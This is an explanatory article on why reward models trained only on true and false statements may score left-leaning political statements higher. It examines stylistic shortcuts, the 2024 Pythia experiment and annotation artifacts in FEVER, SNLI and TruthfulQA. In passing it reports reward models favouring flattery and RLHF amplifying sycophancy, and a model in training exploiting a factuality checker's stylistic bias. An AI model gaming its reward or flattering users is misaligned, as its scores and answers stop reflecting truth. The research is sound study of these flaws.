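# Stylistic shortcuts and political lean in reward models trained for factual accuracy

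## How a reward model trained on facts could come to favour one political side

A reward model is a program that gives a piece of text a single number as a score for how good it is. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a language model (a system that generates text) to give better answers, or to pick the best of several answers. "Better" can mean more helpful, more polite or more accurate. A factual reward model is trained for accuracy alone, on true and false statements, so that it scores the true ones higher.

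*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues at MIT, 2024) found that reward models trained for factual accuracy tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, although the training data held almost no politics. The cause is not settled. One proposed explanation is a stylistic shortcut, a surface feature of the text that a model relies on instead of the property it was meant to learn. True and false statements may differ in wording, for instance in how often they contain "not". If left-wing and right-wing texts differ in the same way, a model that relies on the wording will favour one side even if it never trained on a political text.

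### Scores, pairs and the training loss

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, which has first been trained to predict the next word across a vast body of text. They replace the part that outputs word predictions with a linear layer. This layer takes the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is a single score, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

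Nobody has to decide what score an answer deserves. The training data consist of pairs, and each pair records only which of two answers is the better one: the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard way to learn from such pairs, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

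$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means lowering the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the true answer in a pair scores 1.3 and the false one 0.5. The gap is 0.8, the model gives the true answer a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The push on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the right choice, so a pair that the model gets wrong pulls harder (0.69) than one it already gets right (0.31). Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, because only the gap enters the formula.

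Once training is over, the scores have two main uses. A developer can sample several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. Or the score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the language model generates answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write down the idealised end point of that process:

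$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of each answer before training, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is its probability afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. If one answer scores 0.16 higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{0.16\beta}$, which is 1.17 at $\beta = 1$ but about 5 at $\beta = 10$. A slight preference in the reward model can therefore become a strong one in the chatbot. Elle (2025) says in *Reward Model Perspectives* that any two reward models with the same rankings will train a language model to the same result. That is right for best-of-N sampling, but under the formula above the size of the score gap matters too.

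### From true and false statements to a political lean

A truthfulness dataset is a collection of true and false statements or answers. To train a reward model on one, a developer labels the true statement as chosen and the false one as rejected, and leaves the loss unchanged. Fulay and colleagues did this with four datasets. SciQ (science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions designed to draw out false answers) came with questions that could serve as prompts. For FEVER, a set of claims about people and things in Wikipedia, they wrote a prompt asking for a true statement about the topic. The fourth dataset held simple facts and falsehoods generated by language models. They paired its true and false sentences at random and used a prompt that asked only for a true statement.

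The way true and false statements are paired affects how easily a reward model can rely on a shortcut. The two sentences in one SciQ pair differ only in whether the ozone layer protects the earth from UV radiation or from pollution. A random pair can combine a sentence about the fibre in apples with one about the Danube being the longest river in Africa. Those sentences differ in topic, length and phrasing, any of which could help a model guess which one is true.

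To measure lean, researchers give the finished model political statements that it did not train on. They use matched pairs, one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic: "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents", for example, against a statement that leave should be voluntary and up to employers. The lean is the average score of the left-leaning statements minus that of the right-leaning ones, so a positive number means that the left side scores higher:

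$$\text{lean} = \bar r_L - \bar r_R$$

The raw difference is hard to compare between models, because one model's scores may run from −1 to 1 and another's from −10 to 10. Fulay and colleagues therefore also divide it by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within each side. With equally many statements on both sides, this is

$$d = \frac{\bar r_L - \bar r_R}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{s_L^2 + s_R^2}{2}}$$

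where $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations of the left and right scores. Say the left statements average 0.46, the right ones 0.30, and both spreads are 0.80. The raw lean is 0.16 and the standardised lean 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, a left statement drawn at random then beats a right one drawn at random about 56 percent of the time. Doubling every score would double the raw lean and leave the standardised one alone.

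The lean on matched statements is a fairly narrow measure of a reward model's politics, and other measures can give a different picture. Elle used seven open reward models to score the answer options to public opinion survey questions, turned the scores into a distribution of opinions and compared it with the answers of real demographic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, which most readers would not guess from a left lean on matched statements.

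### The two links of a stylistic shortcut

Statements matched by topic can still differ in wording. Fulay and colleagues describe the stylistic hypothesis in terms of negation: if words like "no" and "not" are more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to give negation lower scores, and so give right-leaning statements lower scores too. For a stylistic feature to have this effect, it must predict truth in the training data and also differ between left-leaning and right-leaning text.

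A simple linear form makes this exact. Write the score of a text as a weighted sum of countable surface features plus a remainder:

$$r(y) = \sum_k w_k f_k(y) + c(y)$$

Here $f_k(y)$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the text (the number of negation words, say), $w_k$ is the weight that training has given to that feature, and $c(y)$ is whatever else goes into the score. Average over the left and right statements, subtract, and the lean splits in two:

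$$\text{lean} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k \left(\bar f_k^{\,L} - \bar f_k^{\,R}\right)}_{\text{stylistic part}} + \left(\bar c^{\,L} - \bar c^{\,R}\right)$$

In an invented example, negation is the only stylistic feature, and each negation word changes the reward model's score by −0.8. Left-leaning statements contain 0.10 negation words on average and right-leaning ones 0.30. The stylistic part of the lean is then −0.8 × (0.10 − 0.30) = +0.16 in favour of left-leaning statements. This could happen even if the training data covered only non-political subjects such as rivers, planets and vitamins.

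The weight depends on how well negation predicts falsehood in the training data. Suppose exactly one statement in each training pair contains a negation word, and it is the false one in 69 percent of the pairs. If the model has no other feature to use, the loss is lowest when σ(−w) = 0.69, which gives w = −0.80. If the false statement contains the negation in only 50 percent of these pairs, negation no longer predicts truth, the best weight is zero, and the lean disappears however differently the two political sides write. The lean also disappears if the weight stays at −0.8 but both sides use 0.20 negation words per statement, even though the model still relies on a shortcut. If the two sides' original rates were swapped, so that the left used more negation, the same model would lean right by 0.16.

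Several features can affect a reward model's political lean at once, and their effects can cancel out, so a model with no measurable lean may still rely on many shortcuts.

A real model could depart from this arithmetic in several ways. It may not use a cue that predicts truth. If it can already recognise the true statement in a pair by other means, the gap between the two scores is already wide, so training on that pair adds little weight to negation. Any weight it does learn may not carry over to political statements. "Chameleons cannot change color" is a factual claim, while most of the political statements are about what *should* happen, and a large network could treat "not" differently in the two. The sum over countable features is also an approximation. Because the final layer is linear, the lean exactly equals that layer's weights times the left-minus-right difference in the model's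 average internal state. Only measurement can show how much of that difference comes from features such as negation counts.

There is decent evidence that reward models absorb cues of this sort, though it comes from models trained on human preferences, not on truth. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used preference dataset. When only one answer was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. By the arithmetic above, a model with no other information would give list formatting a weight of 0.64. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and compared a reward model's choices with people's. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the model's choices and at −0.12 with people's,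 so the model rewarded features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that if human raters systematically favour answers that agree with the user, the learned reward gives those answers a higher average score, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. The problem is milder in a truthfulness dataset, because every label can be correct, with only the wording of the false statements skewed. A model that could perfectly tell truth from falsehood would not need to use the number of negations.

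The two main alternatives to style as an explanation both fall in the remainder $c$. The left-leaning statements may contain more factual content that the model scores as true, or the model may retain political associations from pretraining. Christian and colleagues found this kind of carryover for other values, with reward models trained on identical data still differing according to their underlying language model.

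### Factual scoring in 2025 and 2026

The single-score design is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents the Bradley–Terry reward model as the standard architecture, with sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a language model for factual accuracy with a checklist of facts and a trained truthfulness reward model, so that training does not require searching for evidence.

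Developers can now use evaluators (models that score or compare texts) other than conventional reward models. The simplest is a language-model judge, a general-purpose language model prompted with grading instructions. One early and influential judging prompt included an instruction not to let an answer's length influence the verdict, so its designers clearly had surface features in mind. Generative reward models, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains alongside conventional ones, write a critique of the answer and then derive a score from it.

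Other evaluators search the web for evidence. In the grader described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 lists the factual claims in an answer, and further copies of o3 take the claims in batches of ten, search the web and mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI also ran a similar web-connected grader on prompts typical of ChatGPT use and had people check its verdicts. They agreed with it 75 percent of the time, and when staff looked into the disagreements, they found that the grader had tended to catch more errors than the humans. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes this kind of claim-by-claim checking in the training reward, along with a language-model judge that assesses detail and relevance. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tests such checkers on claims from chatbot answers about misleading information that circulated on Japanese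 social media. Its benchmark allows evidence only from an approved list of websites and excludes two fact-checking sites so that a checker is less likely to find a ready-made verdict.

An evaluator that checks answers against evidence can still favour certain styles. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, retrieved web documents for each answer and had a language model check whether the answer contradicted them. The reward was 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on this reward cut the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 percent. When the reward was instead a judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality, the share rose to 65.4 percent. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1. Stronger support for the stylistic hypothesis comes from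 a third reward, which kept the retrieved evidence but asked the checker for a 0-to-10 factuality rating instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The model in training learned to exploit the checker's bias towards certain styles of response.

The yes-or-no rule also treats political statements differently than a conventional, single-score reward model does. A checker that followed the rule strictly would give a 1 both to the bare opinion that paid family leave should be voluntary and to the opinion that it should be mandatory, because no document contradicts either. The conventional model has no such neutral verdict, so it gives each opinion a number, and the two numbers will almost never be equal.

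## The 2024 experiment that found a left lean and tested for style

Earlier studies had found that language models tend to give more right-leaning answers right after pretraining, and that later training moves them to the left. Because that later training usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, it was unclear which of the three caused the shift. Fulay and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of truthfulness. They first tested three existing reward models, which other groups had trained on ordinary human preferences, to see whether these models had a political lean at all.

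The three reward models came from OpenAssistant, RAFT and UltraRM. The OpenAssistant model is the smallest, the RAFT model has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and UltraRM has 13 billion. All three scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and the standardised lean rose with size. Size may not be the reason, because the models also differ in training data and method. According to *Identifying Political Bias in AI* in Communications of the ACM, the team suspected the human labels, since people who rate answers can let their own opinions affect their ratings. The team trained models on plain facts to try to remove that influence.

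### Sixty reward models trained on facts

For the factual reward models, the team used Pythia, a family of language models from 2023 whose pretraining text is public. They trained three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) on each of the four truthfulness datasets. They repeated each of these twelve combinations five times, using a different random 80 percent of the data each time, for a total of 60 models.

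Each model trained only briefly, passing through its data once in batches of 128 pairs. The dataset of generated facts holds 4,000 statements, so if each statement appears in one pair, a model trained on it received about 13 updates. The project took roughly 20 hours of compute on one type of workstation graphics card.

Before training, the team searched the datasets for political content, because a handful of partisan examples could have produced a lean directly. They had GPT-4 generate keywords for a standard list of political topics, then read every example that matched. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets had some political content. Most of this content was political only in subject. TruthfulQA had 77 hits on the domestic economy and 40 on healthcare, FEVER had 30 on the military, and SciQ had 35 on the environment. Only a few examples had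 a possible slant, such as a SciQ-style question about the main cause of recent global warming, with the answer "human actions". The team removed the flagged examples. A second check, using GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found very little.

After the data was cleaned, left-leaning statements still scored higher on average than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations. If the combinations were independent coin flips, 11 or more would lean left about 0.3 percent of the time, but all twelve used Pythia language models and scored the same political statements, so a quirk of either would affect many of the results. The agreement across datasets surprised Fulay. It also counts slightly against the stylistic hypothesis, which would require four datasets with very different origins to each contain cues that happen to favour the left.

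The lean also usually grew with model size, but there are two reasons to be careful with that trend. First, the team trained every parameter of the 160-million-parameter model but used LoRA for the two larger ones, which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. The training method therefore changes along with the size between the smallest model and the middle one. Second, the chart of the factual models plots average raw scores, so the gap would also grow if larger models' scores were just more spread out.

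Later work tends to cite the result more strongly than the experiment supports. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises it as a finding that optimising for truthfulness amplifies left-leaning tendencies in larger models. Showing amplification would require comparing the lean after training with the lean before it, or with the lean from an otherwise identical run in which the true and false labels were shuffled at random. The 2024 paper describes neither comparison. A baseline matters because a new reward model normally starts with random weights in its final layer, so even an untrained one will score one political side a little above the other. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why 11 of the 12 leans were in the same direction, but it could account for part of the size of any one of them.

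### Unions on one side, the death penalty on the other

To compare topics, Fulay and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the scores. It predicts the score of a statement from the model that gave it, the topic $t$, and whether the statement is right-leaning:

$$r = \alpha_{\text{model}} + \tau_t + (\beta + \gamma_t)\cdot \text{right}$$

Here "right" is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one. The main effect $\beta$ applies to every topic, and the coefficient $\gamma_t$ adjusts it for topic $t$. The lean on topic $t$, left minus right, is $-(\beta + \gamma_t)$.

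The published coefficients are easy to misread because they are only the adjustments $\gamma_t$, and a positive number means an adjustment towards the right. The leans below also include the main effect, which is −0.050 for the factual models and −0.516 for the ready-made preference models.

| Topic | Factual models: coefficient | Factual models: lean | Preference models: coefficient | Preference models: lean |
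|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.182 | +0.232 | −0.153 | +0.669 |
| Renewable energy | −0.061 | +0.111 | −0.344 | +0.860 |
| Climate change | −0.016 | +0.066 | −0.855 | +1.371 |
| Healthcare | +0.067 | −0.017 | −0.028 | +0.544 |
| Taxation | +0.081 | −0.031 | +0.641 | −0.125 |
| Death penalty | +0.201 | −0.151 | +0.033 | +0.483 |

The two groups of models score on different scales, so only the pattern within a column pair is worth comparing. The preference models lean right on one of the fifteen topics in the regression, taxation. The factual models lean right on five, clearly on the death penalty and by small margins on taxation, education, healthcare and higher education.

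The paper's summary lists climate, energy and labour unions as the topics with an especially strong left lean. The factual models show this lean on unions and renewable energy, but hardly on climate change, where the coefficient of −0.016 is smaller in magnitude than its standard error of 0.022. The strong climate result comes from the preference models.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the politics of particular issues in pretraining. The reversal on the death penalty also fits a simpler explanation, that the models score approval above objection. In most of the sample pairs, the left-leaning statement supports some programme and the right-leaning one objects to it or wants less of it. On the death penalty, the left normally objects. A preference for approval would therefore make the models lean left on unions and right on the death penalty, as they do. This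 is only a guess from the topics, and testing it would require counting approving and objecting language in the statements.

### How GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements

The experiment measured every political lean using TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements. The team generated the set because existing instruments were too small. The Political Compass test, for example, has only a few statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the pairs in batches of 50 and labelled each pair with its topic.

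If the two statements in a pair differ in style as well as politics, a reward model's preference for one side could reflect either difference. According to the paper's main text, the model that generated the pairs had instructions to keep the two statements as similar as possible in style and length. But the prompt printed in the appendix specifies only 50 pairs, "left-leaning and right-leaning in nature", and the output format. The prompt for the true and false facts, printed a page later, does require statements of roughly the same length. The team may have shortened the political prompt for print, or the main text may be mistaken. Either way, there is no good reason to assume that the two sides match in style.

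The sample pairs do not look matched. One sets a promise that investment in clean energy "will create jobs and lead to a more sustainable future" against a complaint that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A few pairs are not enough to establish a general difference between the two sides.

The team's quality checks tested whether statements had the intended political lean. Two researchers read random samples and found no statements that were apolitical or on the wrong side. The team also used Gemma-2B, a small language model, to estimate how likely each statement was to be liberal or conservative. Left-leaning statements got an average probability of 0.81 for "liberal", and right-leaning ones got 0.65 for "conservative", so the right-leaning half was somewhat less distinct, at least by Gemma's estimates. GPT-3.5 gave the expected label to nearly all the statements in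 a random sample of 300 pairs.

These checks could not test for a difference in style between the two sides, but they turned up a hint of one. Some of the statements with the most doubtful labels expressed one side's view in the other side's style. The team's example is a right-leaning statement that parents should be free to choose early education that fits their values. They describe its register (the overall manner of a text) as "a register more typical of the left". If the researchers could recognise a left-wing register in this statement, the other statements presumably have registers too.

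The paper acknowledges that it cannot rule out a systematic difference in style, but argues that the risk is smaller because the dataset contains many statements on similar topics in slightly different words. This variation helps random differences in phrasing average out over thousands of pairs, but it would not remove a stylistic pattern that appeared every time GPT-3.5 wrote as a conservative. Because many statements are near-duplicates, the 13,855 pairs are also not fully independent, so the regression's standard errors are probably too small.

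GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, so any stylistic differences between them reflect how it imitates the left and the right. A reward model that leans left on these statements could lean less, or not at all, on text by actual politicians or voters.

### The three-word-sequence test

Fulay and colleagues tested the stylistic hypothesis with a shallow baseline, a simple classifier that can use only word counts. They trained it on the same true and false statements as the neural reward models, then ran it on the political pairs. If it leaned the same way as those models, simple features of the wording would be enough to produce the lean.

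The classifier was naive Bayes. It breaks a statement into single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences, and adds up how much each one points to truth or falsehood:

$$s(y) = \log\frac{P(T)}{P(F)} + \sum_g n_g(y)\,\log\frac{P(g \mid T)}{P(g \mid F)}$$

$P(T)$ and $P(F)$ are the shares of true and false statements in training, $n_g(y)$ is the number of times sequence $g$ occurs in statement $y$, and $P(g \mid T)$ and $P(g \mid F)$ are its frequencies in the true and the false training text. By default the software adds one to every count, so that a sequence missing from the true or the false text does not get a frequency of zero. If "not" occurs 10 times in the true statements and 30 times in the false ones, and the two sets of text are equally long, each "not" adds log(11/31) = −1.04 to the score.

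On the generated facts, the classifier's lean resembled that of the neural models, and the team considered stylistic artifacts the most likely explanation for that dataset. On TruthfulQA, FEVER and SciQ, the classifier's lean had no clear relationship to the neural models' lean in direction or size. The team concluded that style does not seem to explain most of the lean.

The result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that plain negation words were the main cause in all four datasets. "Not" and "no" occur in both factual and political text, and naive Bayes would give them a weight, so the classifier should have shown a left lean on more than one dataset.

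Even there, the test is noisy. The score adds up all the weights, and with small datasets many of them are due to chance. A word that occurs in two false statements and no true ones gets a weight of log(1/3) = −1.10, slightly larger in magnitude than the weight "not" gets from 40 occurrences. If that word is "employers" or "benefits", it could change thousands of political scores. These chance weights could hide a real effect of negation in the total, so finding it would require looking at the contribution of "not" separately.

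The larger problem is that the political statements may share little vocabulary with the training data. A naive Bayes classifier usually ignores any sequence of words that did not appear in training. The statement "Paid family leave should be voluntary and determined by employers" contains 27 sequences of one to three words. A set of science questions will include "be", "and", "by" and perhaps "determined by", but almost certainly not "Paid family leave" or "voluntary and determined". Most of the statement then contributes nothing, and the lean depends on a few function words and any other sequences that happen to appear in the training data. The paper does not report how much vocabulary the political statements share with each dataset, or how well the classifier could tell true from false. Without those two numbers, it is hard to know whether the classifier found no useful cue in training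 or found cues that did not appear in the political statements.

SciQ was almost certain to give a weak result. The two statements in a SciQ pair differ only in the answer, so every other word occurs equally often on both sides and gets a weight of about zero. Only words in the answers, such as "velocity" and "trajectory", can get larger weights, and they have little to do with political topics like taxes or unions.

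A neural reward model could still learn a stylistic shortcut from SciQ. Substituting a wrong answer often makes the sentence read strangely, as in "protective energy from a warm cola results in melting", or breaks the grammar, as in "a statement is considered a valid if it is open to being falsified". True statements therefore tend to have more natural, predictable wording, which a pretrained language model detects well because it was trained to predict the next word. If left-leaning political statements were slightly more predictable to the model, it would score them higher, even though they share almost no vocabulary with SciQ. Naive Bayes cannot represent how predictable a sentence's wording is or whether its tone is measured. It also cannot treat "incapable of" in FEVER's false claims and "discourages" in a political statement as two forms of the same negative manner.

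It cannot use length either. If true answers averaged 12 words and false ones 8, with the same mix of words in both, each word's frequency would be equal on the two sides and every weight would be zero. This gap is odd because Fulay and colleagues introduce the test by comparing the possible effect of negation with the known preference of some reward models for longer answers.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) illustrates how abstract the features inside a neural network can be. Tam used text from the US Congress to look for a partisan direction inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from 2024. A direction here is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, which is also what a reward model's final layer computes. A single direction ranked a random pair of texts, one from each party, in the right order about 95 percent of the time. When she strengthened or removed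 that direction during generation, both the stance and the register of the output changed.

If Pythia contains a similar direction, and if training on facts makes the score vary along it even slightly, left-leaning and right-leaning statements will score differently even without any shared words. This is only a possibility, because Tam studied a different model and did not study reward models. Her result also complicates the question itself, because a direction that carries both stance and register cannot show which of the two a reward model is responding to.

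The one positive result has two weaknesses. Naive Bayes counts content words along with stylistic ones. If true statements in the generated set mention health or nature more often, and left-leaning statements do too, the classifier will lean left because of subject matter. The match may also have appeared in this dataset because language models wrote both the generated facts and the political pairs, whereas the other three datasets came from people or were built from human-written text. Statements by GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 probably share more words and phrasing with each other than with human-written text. If so, the classifier would probably find a match only in the generated set, whether or not style caused the left lean in all four datasets.

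So the null result on three datasets is weak evidence against style in general causing the left lean, and moderate evidence against a few common words causing most of it.

### No replication so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2024 experiment on reward models from 2025 or 2026. Christian and colleagues, writing in January 2026, note that the 2024 paper left the source of the lean open. They name pretraining as the source of bias in reward models, but they tested this on words for values, such as "freedom" and "love", not on political statements. Everything known about the lean of reward models trained only on facts still comes from three Pythia models from 2023, the largest about a tenth the size of the largest reward models in current use.

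Elle's study comes closest to checking the ready-made models by a second method. It covers seven reward models, including UltraRM and the OpenAssistant model that Fulay's team had tested, and most of its results date from late 2024. On public opinion surveys, groups with more extreme political ideologies were among those the models matched worst, while people who gave their party as "Other" were matched better than most. The seven models largely agreed on which parties' supporters they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.83. These results are compatible with a left lean on paired statements, because a model can prefer the milder of two left-wing answers and still prefer left-wing answers to right-wing ones. But they don't confirm that lean, so no second method has confirmed it, even for these models.

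Research on chat models gives some indirect support for the effect of size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a voting-advice tool for the German federal election to compare language models' answers with the parties' positions. The models were closer to left-leaning parties, especially the larger models. However, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that the measured bias often changed with the wording of the prompt, although models trained to follow instructions were generally further left. Neither study shows how training on facts affects a reward model.

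Fulay told Communications of the ACM that the team planned to compare how the models internally represent political statements and statements from the truthfulness datasets. The comparison would help test a possibility he raised, that the models already associate truth with one political side and that training on impartial facts strengthens the association. Rerunning the experiment with newer base models, a shuffled-label control and political statements written by people would also be useful. The original took 20 hours of computing, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

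## Surface cues that mark true answers in truthfulness datasets

A reward model can learn a stylistic shortcut only if the wording of its training data predicts which statements are true. FEVER and TruthfulQA, two of the four datasets that Fulay and colleagues used, contain many cues of this kind. But the most obvious one, negation, marks false statements in FEVER and true ones in TruthfulQA.

### Guessing the label from half the input

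The best-known early case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (a contradiction). A model then has to classify each sentence as one of the three. This should be impossible without the caption. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs running through a field, but it would fit a different caption.

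In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions, using only single words and two-word sequences. It got 67.0 percent right on SNLI, where always guessing the most common class gets 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it got 53.9 percent right, compared with 35.4 percent for guessing the most common class.

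They called the patterns behind this result annotation artifacts, meaning surface features that predict the label because of how people wrote the dataset. People who write many sentences in a hurry fall back on a few tricks. The easiest way to contradict a caption is to deny something in it, so "nobody", "no" and "never" mark contradictions. So does "sleeping", because sleeping rules out almost any other activity. For an entailment, workers often made the caption vaguer, changing "dog" to "animal", or deleted words. For a neutral sentence, they tended to add a purpose or a cause. This made neutral sentences longer, and half of the sentences with at least 12 words are neutral. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that most strongly mark entailments.

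The classifier did well by combining many weak cues. Each of the five words that most strongly signal contradiction appears in at most 3.2 percent of SNLI's contradictions. A test that counts only one or two words can therefore miss most of the cues a model could use.

Models that see the caption also seem to use the cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sentences by whether their caption-blind classifier had labeled them correctly. The best model that saw the caption scored 93.4 percent on the sentences the classifier got right and 72.7 percent on those it got wrong. Some of that gap may exist because sentences that one classifier gets wrong are harder in general.

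### FEVER: "did not", "refused to" and "only ever"

Annotators created FEVER's false claims in much the same way, by altering true claims to make them false. In the full task, a model uses evidence from Wikipedia to decide whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to judge because the evidence is insufficient. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on the claims without the evidence. BERT reached 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing, and scored about 8 points below a leading system that used the evidence.

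BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it might have learned many of the facts there. To check, the team trained an older kind of network twice, once with pretrained word representations, which encode some knowledge of the world, and once with random ones, which encode none. Accuracy was 57.3 percent with the pretrained representations and 54.1 percent with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing came from patterns in the claims.

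To find those patterns, the team ranked phrases by local mutual information, which is high for phrases that are both frequent and closely tied to one label:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here $p(l \mid w)$ is the share of a phrase $w$'s occurrences that fall in claims with label $l$, and $p(l)$ is that label's share overall. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common with the phrase than overall. The factor $p(w,l)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs with label $l$, divided by all phrase occurrences in the data. Without this factor, a phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would rank at the top because 100 percent of its occurrences are in refuted claims.

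These are five of the ten two-word phrases most strongly tied to refuted claims in the training data:

| Phrase | LMI (millionths) | Share of occurrences in refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% |
| failed to | 613 | 88% |
| only ever | 526 | 86% |

If refuted claims make up about a fifth of the training text, the logarithm for "did not" is log(0.83/0.20) = 1.42. Dividing the phrase's score, 0.001478, by 1.42 gives 0.00104, so about one in every thousand two-word sequences is a "did not" in a refuted claim. "Yet to" is a slightly better sign of falsehood, but by the same calculation it occurs in refuted claims less than half as often, so its score is about half as high.

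The team then built a test set in which these phrases could not help. For example, they took the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its supporting evidence, then wrote a new claim that he is American and new evidence to support it. Swapping the evidence between the two claims gives two refuted pairs. Each claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a model that ignores the evidence gets exactly half right. Doing this for 239 original pairs produced 956 pairs in total. The accuracy of BERT with evidence fell from 86.2 percent on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.3 percent on the newly written pairs, and two other systems fell by similar amounts.

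*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) reports a smaller fall on a larger version of this test set. BERT dropped from 86.9 to 74.8 percent, and RoBERTa, a later model, dropped from 88.1 to 78.3. Better models apparently rely on the cues less, but RoBERTa still lost about 10 points.

Both studies tested systems that had access to evidence. The FEVER reward models in the 2024 experiment did not, so they had to score each claim from its wording and what they had learned in pretraining. A model with 160 million parameters will have learned very little about an obscure film or musician, so the wording is likely to matter more than it did for BERT with evidence.

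In the ten FEVER pairs that Fulay and colleagues printed, six of the false claims contain "not", "refused to", "incapable of" or "only ever", and none of the true claims do. Many of the true claims are also vague, such as "Judy Greer was in a film" and "R. Kelly created an audio work". SNLI workers similarly tended to remove detail to make a sentence safely true.

### TruthfulQA: "no" and "nothing"

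Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* so that some people would answer them falsely because of a misconception, and collected several true and several false reference answers for each. They took the true answers from Wikipedia or another source and added common variations. For the false answers, they also searched the internet for superstitions and conspiracy theories on the subject.

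Researchers often turned these answers into a multiple-choice test, which had a serious flaw. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported an analysis by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, who found that a simple decision procedure could in theory score 79.6 percent without seeing the questions. Only one option could be correct, so if one answer said that a song was about smoking weed and another that it was about smoking marijuana, both had to be wrong. Picking the odd one out also worked well. The version of the procedure that they built got about two-thirds of the answers right.

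A reward model cannot use either trick because it scores each answer without seeing the others. But the finding led the TruthfulQA team to release a binary-choice version in January 2025, with one true and one false answer per question, which made it easier to compare the wording of true and false answers.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, published that comparison in September 2026. They described each answer by six surface features:

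- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges
- its number of words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, then classified each answer as true or false without using the question. It was 68.9 percent accurate on the 790 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

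Most of this comes from negation. About 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 percent of the false ones. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing both negation features lowers accuracy to 58.2 percent. Hedging matters far less. True answers hedge about once in 200 words and false ones about once in 500, but both rates are so low that removing the feature lowers accuracy by less than one point.

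The six features cannot capture every surface cue. Namjoo and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose between the answers without the question. It reached 83 percent, 14 points higher than the six features, but some of that gain may come from the model's factual knowledge rather than from style.

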